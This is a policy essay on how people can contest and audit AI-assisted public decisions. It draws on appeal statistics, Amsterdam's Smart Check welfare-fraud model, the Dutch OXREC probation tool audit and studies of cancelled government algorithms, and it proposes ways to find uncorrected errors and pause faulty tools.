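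Parents in England can appeal against a council's decision about support for a child with special educational needs. They appealed against 3.2% of eligible decisions in 2024, according to BERA's *The English SEND tribunal appeal rate*. Of the 11,157 appeals the tribunal decided in the school year 2023/24, 11,007 went in the family's favour, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Special Educational Needs* (2025). This overstates the families' success, because the figures count a case as a win if the parents won most of it, as the law firm Browne Jacobson explains in *SEND tribunal data released*.

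Medicare Advantage insurers often require patients to get approval before treatment, and some use AI to review the requests. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the US health policy organisation KFF, found that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals.

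| Decision | Appealed | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| First PIP decision, 2021–2025 | 7% | 65% of those heard |
| Later review of a PIP award, 2021–2025 | 4% | 80% of those heard |
| Special educational needs, England | 3.2% | 99% of those decided |
| Medicare Advantage refusal, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7%, some only in part |

These success rates are not error rates for all decisions, because people with good cases are probably more likely to appeal. KFF adds that a reversal may mean only that the first request lacked a document. However, about 3.6 million Medicare Advantage refusals went unchallenged. If only one in five of those was wrong, about 725,000 mistakes went uncorrected, nearly twice the number of refusals reversed on appeal.

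Automatic independent review may improve the earlier stage as well. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals of non-urgent requests in Medicare Advantage. The rate was 47% in Medicaid plans run by private companies and 43% in plans sold through the federal insurance marketplace, where no such automatic review exists. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that expecting an outside check makes insurers review appeals more carefully. That is plausible, though the three markets also differ in their patients and rules.

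### Sixty corrections for 800 mistakes

Suppose a department wrongly refuses 800 people. If 10% of them appeal and 75% of those appeals succeed, the tribunal hears 80 of these cases and corrects 60. The other 740 wrong decisions, 92.5% of the total, stand. An observer who looked only at the success rate might still think the appeal system was working well.

More accurate tribunal rulings would help little. A tribunal that never made an error would correct 80 wrong decisions and leave 720 uncorrected. If advocates and simpler forms raised the share of people who appeal to 40%, the existing tribunal would correct 240.

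Averages can also hide who benefits. Suppose half of the 800 people have a relative or adviser to help them, and 18% of this group appeal, compared with 2% of those without help. The total is still 80 appeals and 60 corrections, but 54 of the corrections go to people with help and six to people without.

One successful appeal can matter far more than the other 59 if it reveals a shared fault. If the software mixed up tenants in 200 of the 800 cases, the department could correct all 200 after losing one appeal. After Robodebt, it would be unwise to rely on a department to do this unless the law requires it.

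### The case for a right to contest AI

Lawmakers in the United States have mostly preferred to regulate whole systems through audits and impact assessments. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that individuals should also have a right to contest significant decisions that AI makes or helps to make, whether in government or in a company. They model this right on the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. Even a good audit would not correct the police visits in Ms Price's file or find Mrs Harker's missing letter.

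Kaminski and Urban also compare existing rights to contest decisions and find that they differ in how much lawmakers specify in advance. The GDPR gives a right to contest a solely automated decision but sets out no detailed procedure for doing so. The US Fair Credit Billing Act sets deadlines for disputing a credit card charge and for the card company's reply, and bars the company from collecting the disputed amount while it investigates. Laws also differ in whether they specify the grounds on which a person is entitled to win. If the law specifies no grounds, the council can read Ms Price's letter and still keep the plan.

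In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) examines whether people accept an authority's right to decide, which accuracy alone does not secure. He proposes a "principle of contestation", with accessible challenges, impartial review, published timelines and remedies that correct both the result and the rule behind it. Such remedies would deal with the 200 confused tenancies. His argument also supports a hearing for someone who turns out to be wrong, because she may accept the plan more readily after an independent person has listened to her.

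*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) focuses on what a court needs in order to review a US agency that uses AI. The agency would keep a dossier on each system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. A software update that in effect changed the rule the system applies would require a new procedure, and courts would defer to agencies that had audited their tools against set standards. The dossier would help Ms Price show that a tool was unsuitable. Deference could hurt her if a judge treated a good audit as evidence about her own case, so courts should defer only on the tool's general reliability.

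The institutions that receive challenges can also weaken formal rights. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 disputes in which organisations denied responsibility, played down the harm, restricted people's ability to challenge them, defended the algorithm, avoided scrutiny, or delayed and made tactical concessions. Many of the challengers' successes were partial or reversible. The sample consists of well-documented disputes, so it does not show how common each tactic is, but Australia's handling of Robodebt rulings fits the pattern. Pi and colleagues advise challengers to rely on procedural rights instead of purely technical arguments, and to keep up the pressure after they win. Ms Price, for example, would find it easier to prove that nobody showed her the summary than that the model is inaccurate.

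Some faults are too small or too scattered for any one person to pursue. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes group rights to contest AI systems. With such rights, a tenants' association could challenge the council's address matching for everyone. The association would still need access to the council's data, and winning would not decide whether Leo needs a plan.

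### Cost, delay and a flood of appeals

Appeals are expensive, and British tribunals are already struggling. Benefit appeals rose by 55% in a year, to 46,000 in the three months to June 2026, and about 129,000 were waiting at the end of June. Allowing appeals against every serious council decision would lengthen the queue unless the government paid for more judges. But the number might be manageable in child protection. If a council puts 500 children on child protection plans each year and families appeal at the same rate as PIP claimants, the tribunal would receive 35 cases a year from that council.

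Part of the cost comes from decisions that should have been right the first time. The department conceded before the hearing in 45% of appeals against later reviews of PIP awards. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* argues that challenging a single decision can uncover systemic errors and save money in the long run. Those savings are likely only if somebody has to act on what the appeal reveals, because a public body that corrects only the file it lost on will pay for more appeals over the same error.

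Appeals could also delay help for a child in danger, but only if the law automatically suspends protection during an appeal. Leo's social worker can keep visiting while the panel considers the plan, and a court can still make an emergency order.

Defensive decisions are a more serious problem. Caputo describes a "scrutability tax" of delay, cost and defensive paperwork that procedural safeguards have imposed on US agencies. A social worker who expects an appeal may spend an afternoon justifying the decision in the file instead of visiting a family. Worse, parents will appeal against a plan but hardly anyone will appeal when the council decides not to make one, so cautious managers could reduce appeals by leaving more children without protection. A partial remedy is to let the school, a relative or an advocate for the child request an independent review of a decision to close the case. The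 council should also publish how often it acts and how often it closes cases, to reveal any sudden fall in plans after the new right begins.

Language models have made it much easier to write an appeal. That could help people who were wrongly refused and didn't know how to begin, but it also helps people with weak cases. In the earlier example, suppose that 20 people who were rightly refused appealed as well as the 80 who were wrongly refused, and that the tribunal corrected 60 mistakes. If AI raises the number of appeals from rightly refused people to 400 and from wrongly refused people to 240, the tribunal will correct 180 mistakes, three times as many as before, but it will have to hear 640 cases, more than six times as many.

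Nobody has shown that this explains the rise in British benefit appeals, and the official statistics do not attribute the rise to AI. If weak AI-written appeals are behind it, the success rate should fall as those cases reach a hearing. Claimants won 60% of hearings in the latest quarter, the same as a year earlier, but appeals take 37 weeks on average, so the tribunal had probably not yet heard most of the new ones.

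One response is to make appeals harder to start. *Civil Justice in the Age of AI* (Deputat, 2025), a master's thesis on civil courts, considers safeguards that vary with a dispute's value and complexity, and ways to prevent abuse of the right to challenge AI-assisted decisions. A money threshold makes little sense for a child protection plan, and a permission stage like the one for appeals against barring decisions favours people who know how to present a legal argument. A short form would be fairer. It could ask which fact is wrong, what the official overlooked and what result the person wants, and the council would have to reply to those points within a week. If Ms Price wrote that the police visits concerned the previous tenant, one telephone call could confirm it, and the conference could reconsider Leo's case without waiting for a tribunal.

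## Finding the errors that nobody appeals

The three police visits in Leo's file were to the previous tenant. Suppose she now lives across town with her three-year-old daughter, Ella, and the software recorded the visits only against the old address. When Ella's nursery reports a bruise, the summary leaves out the visits and the council closes the report. Ms Price can see the false statement about her family and challenge it, but Ella's mother may never hear that there was a report, and Ella is too young to complain.

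A man who phones for an ambulance with chest pain does not know his place in the queue, so he cannot tell if software has ranked his call too low. If he dies waiting, his family may assume that the service was busy. Even when a benefit decision reaches claimants by letter, few appeal. An agency that wants to find the cases it wrongly judged safe or closed has to look for them itself.

### Rereading closed cases

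The most direct check is to pick closed cases at random and give each one to an experienced colleague who had no part in it. The colleague reads the original documents without the AI's score or summary and decides whether the agency should have closed the case. If a child still seems to be in danger, somebody visits at once.

Suppose a council closes 10,000 reports a year and 1% of those closures are wrong, which leaves 100 children without help. A random sample of 300 files will contain three of these errors on average, but there is about a 5% chance (0.99^300) that it will contain none. A council that rereads 300 files and finds no mistakes can therefore be fairly confident that it wrongly closes fewer than 1% of cases. It cannot conclude that it makes no mistakes, because if 50 of the 10,000 closures were wrong, a sample of 300 would miss all of them 22% of the time.

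The calculation also assumes that the colleague recognises every wrong closure. If the colleague recognises only half, the council needs about 600 files to get the same assurance. The council can measure that share by planting files with known mistakes, as it would for ordinary reviewers.

A council can find more wrong closures with the same number of checks if it focuses on files where errors are more likely. Suppose the summary tool failed to read some pages in one in ten closed files, and those files contain 60% of the wrong closures. If the council checks 150 files from that group and 150 from the rest, it will find nine or ten wrong closures on average, compared with three if it chose all 300 at random. It still needs to check files from the rest, because nobody knows in advance every way the software can fail.

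Rereading has a serious limit. A colleague who reread Ella's file would probably close her case again, because the file looks complete and the police visits are in another one. To find such cases, the council has to compare its closures with outside information, such as the later hospital visits that the researchers in Colorado used. An ambulance service could compare the priority of each call with what the crew found on arrival. The Spanish review of killings after VioGén assessments also worked backwards from outcomes, but it could begin only after women had died.

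### Differences too small to notice

Bias can be just as hard to see in a single case. If a department wrongly refuses 5% of claimants from one group and 6% from another, the extra refusals look like ordinary mistakes, but among 10,000 claimants from each group they add up to 100 people. The department would need to know the right answer for about 8,000 claims from each group, far more than anyone will reread, to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap.

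Rerunning a claim with only the claimant's nationality changed takes less work, but it won't reveal bias in how officials respond to the output, or bias that enters through other details, such as the claimant's neighbourhood. Comparing real results across groups is still necessary, and Amsterdam's experience shows that this is difficult even for a city that tries hard.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

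Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to select which social assistance applications to investigate. The model scored each application on 15 items, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to staff who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, an employee first checked whether the flag was justified, a second investigated, and a third made the decision.

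The city gave journalists the model and ran their tests on its own data, because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the first version. The last row of this table follows from the published figures:

| | Dutch nationals | Other nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
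| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Flagged, among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Not flagged, among those who warranted investigation | 56% | 41% |

Flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong, but applicants of other nationalities were more likely to be wrongly flagged. Amsterdam chose to even out the share of all applicants wrongly flagged between groups, because the harm comes from needless investigations. That is reasonable for welfare checks, but a child protection agency that did the same would measure how evenly it spreads needless visits and ignore the last row, which would show the children it missed.

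Before the model affected anyone, the city ran it on about a year's past applications and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged. This check could reveal wrongful flags, but not mistakes in the applications the model let through. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as others to be wrongly flagged. The city also tested its own caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

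The data scientists then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had warranted investigation, they gave more weight to those from Western applicants and less to those from non-Western applicants. They did the reverse for applications that had not warranted investigation. Most of the gap disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

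The good results did not last in the live pilot in 2023, which covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. It also sent more people to investigators than before and was hardly better at picking the right ones. One likely reason it flagged too many people is that more than half of the past cases used for training had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. A higher threshold for flagging could have fixed that, but Lighthouse Reports found no simple explanation for the reversed bias.

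The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a milder account, reporting that wrongful flags fell, that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists' account of performance deserves more weight because they published the underlying figures. The two accounts of bias are easier to reconcile. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. Women would then be wrongly flagged about 22% more often than men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time, so a pilot of this size could neither prove discrimination nor rule it out.

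The city's own analysts found the bias without any applicant having to appeal. The journalists added that the model also wrongly flagged parents more often, a bias the city had not checked for. The Participation Council, a body of benefit recipients and advocates, had objected much earlier. In March 2022 it advised the city to stop, arguing that the model threatened applicants' rights for little gain. In response, the developers removed age and some other items from the model but continued the project.

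Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023, after the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy. Applications went back to the caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured. By mid-2025, the city had postponed its promised report on that bias several times.

The public register is misleading about how the trial ended. Its entry lists Smart Check as out of use, but after an update in September 2025 it still contained the claim that the model selects applications better than staff do. A register should include the results of a trial as well as what was expected beforehand.

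### An audit that opened the code

Dutch probation officers use OXREC to estimate whether a suspect or offender will commit another crime within two years. They must use it whenever they advise prosecutors and judges. In 2025 the justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) compared the probation service's program code with the published formula. Its report *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* says that since 2018 the software had used the prisoners' formula for people who were not in prison, and vice versa. The software had also given drug problems too little weight.

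The inspectorate simulated the tool's results with and without the faults. It estimates that a correct version would have put about 21% of cases in a different risk category for general reoffending, usually a higher one. For violent reoffending the figure was about 6%, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). The inspectorate did not examine whether the wrong scores changed anyone's advice or sentence.

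Appeals were unlikely to expose the swapped formulas. A defendant whose score was too low had no reason to object, and one whose score was too high would have had to work out from a single result that the software was using another group's formula. In 2020 a law professor warned that the tool might lead to ethnic profiling, partly because it used a neighbourhood score and income, and the probation service took no action. The published formula was enough for that criticism, but only someone with access to the service's software could discover the swap. Before the launch, a few people could probably have found it in an afternoon by working out some scores with a calculator.

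Auditors therefore need a legal right to the code, the data and the closed files. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports spent two years pursuing the material behind a welfare scoring system in Rotterdam, and few of the people under investigation realised that software had flagged them, according to the organisation's *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*. Rotterdam admitted that it had never run the code designed to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and later suspended the system.

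Incident reports can catch problems between audits. The Home Office's little-used inbox for faulty asylum summaries suggests that voluntary reporting finds very little. Mackenzie-Gray Scott proposes mandatory incident reporting in the UK, along with periodic audits that could supply expert evidence for judicial review cases. A duty to report works best if it names the events that trigger it. For example, it could require a council to report every serious injury that a child suffers within six months of the council closing their case, whether or not anyone suspects the software. If staff had to report only when they suspected the software, they would report almost nothing about Ella.

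### Sixty-one systems that governments stopped

Smart Check and OXREC came to light through unusually thorough testing. In *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab searched more widely for automated systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled. They asked experts in several countries and searched public documents and news reports, mostly in 2020, and found 61 systems: 33 in North America, 11 in Europe outside the UK, 10 in the UK and seven in Australia and New Zealand. Thirty-two were in policing and justice, 12 in welfare and benefits, and five in child protection.

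Most systems had more than one reason for ending:

| Factor in the decision | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| The agency's concerns about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |

Eighteen of the 61 were advance bans or moratoriums, mainly on facial recognition. Public bodies stopped 31 of the other 43 systems (nearly three-quarters) only after they were in use and already affecting people. They stopped nine after a pilot and three during development.

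The list has no category for individual appeals. "Legal action" comes closest, but nine of those 19 cases were city councils passing bans, which leaves about ten lawsuits and formal complaints. Appeals may still have played a part, since the list records what led to each decision, not who first noticed the fault. In Robodebt, claimants' victories at tribunals exposed the flaw years before the government gave it up.

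The agencies' own doubts top the list. *Automating public services* (Dent, 2024) gives British examples. Hackney ended a pilot meant to identify at-risk families because the information was not good enough, and residents also criticised its handling of privacy. Bristol dropped a tool for checking benefit claims because it did not save the promised staff time. An agency easily notices that kind of failure because it affects the agency's own work, but it has much less reason to notice when a tool saves time and fails to identify children at risk.

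Redden and colleagues could find only cancellations that left a public trace, so their numbers cannot show how often public systems fail. A faulty tool that nobody has examined stays in use and does not appear on their list. The German state of Baden-Württemberg set an example worth copying when it invited outside researchers to evaluate its predictive policing software and then decided not to keep it.

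### Who can switch a tool off

People who run a project are badly placed to end it. Members of the Smart Check team did not think the pilot's results justified scrapping the model, and its manager wanted about 12 more months to improve it. That was a defensible view of an experiment, but applicants would have borne the risk. Groot Wassink could stop the project because he was accountable to the city council and was not responsible for the software.

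Politicians have their own bias, because an algorithm scandal can damage them more than caseworkers' ordinary errors. One told the council that he would have found a biased algorithm very hard to justify. A stopping rule should therefore compare the tool with whatever will replace it. If a diagnostic system misses 10% of sepsis cases and doctors alone miss 20%, switching it off because it misses too many would kill patients.

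A service that has no replacement for a faulty tool may keep using it, as happened with OXREC. The inspectorate reported its first findings to the probation service and the ministry in mid-2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but did not pause the tool until 12 February 2026. Asked about the delay, the junior justice minister said staff first needed new working arrangements to protect the quality of their advice (van Bruggen (2026), in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*). Colleagues began checking each other's assessments, an arrangement that a service could plan before it installs a tool.

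It is probably best to let several people pause a system and to make restarting it harder. Before launch, the agency would set limits, such as a maximum share of wrong closures in the random sample, and name an official who must pause the system when results exceed them. If that official does not act, an independent regulator could order a pause. To restart the system, the agency would have to show the regulator that it had found and fixed the cause. Courts could still intervene, but only after somebody sues.

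Mackenzie-Gray Scott also proposes sunset clauses, under which approval for a high-risk system expires on a fixed date. The agency that wants to keep the tool then has to do the work of renewing its approval. If OXREC's approval had expired after two years, the service would have had to test it in 2020. A renewal based only on paperwork could still have missed the swap, so the test has to include the software that staff actually use.

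### From one appeal to similar cases

A successful appeal is also a free audit result, if someone is obliged to use it. When Mrs Harker wins because the summary tool could not read five pages of her records, the department should have to do the following:

1. Decide whether the cause was particular to her claim or could have affected others, and give the tribunal its reasons.
2. Search its decision records for refusals in which the same version of the tool failed to read some pages.
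3. Reread those files, starting with the people who could suffer most, without waiting for them to apply.
4. Correct the wrong decisions, tell the people concerned, and report the numbers to an auditor by a fixed date.

If the search finds 900 refusals and each takes half an hour to reread, one official could finish in about 12 weeks. The review should not leave anyone worse off because they received a wrong decision. Otherwise, claimants would have a reason to hope that nobody appeals.

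The search should also cover decisions that favoured the person in the file, because the same fault can also do harm by wrongly favouring someone. OXREC's swapped formulas overstated the risk for people outside prison and understated it for prisoners, so one successful challenge to a high score could have exposed thousands that were too low. If a barred teaching assistant shows that the DBS's summary left out a scanned reference, the DBS should look for closed referrals whose summaries left out a scanned warning. When Ms Price proves that the police visits were not hers, the council should ask whose they were, which would lead it to Ella.

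Reopening closed cases is hard on people who thought the matter was over. A teaching assistant whom the DBS cleared three years ago has planned their life around that decision. The DBS should reopen the case only if the fault could have changed the result, and should give the assistant the same chance to respond as in a new case.

Sometimes the records are too poor to correct past errors. Van Bruggen told parliament that nobody can establish afterwards whether OXREC's faults led to different advice, because the advice rested on human judgement that cannot be reconstructed. The service cannot recover what each officer would have written, but if it has kept the answers officers entered, it can run the correct formula on them, list everyone whose risk category changes and reread those files, starting with people who are still under supervision or due for release.
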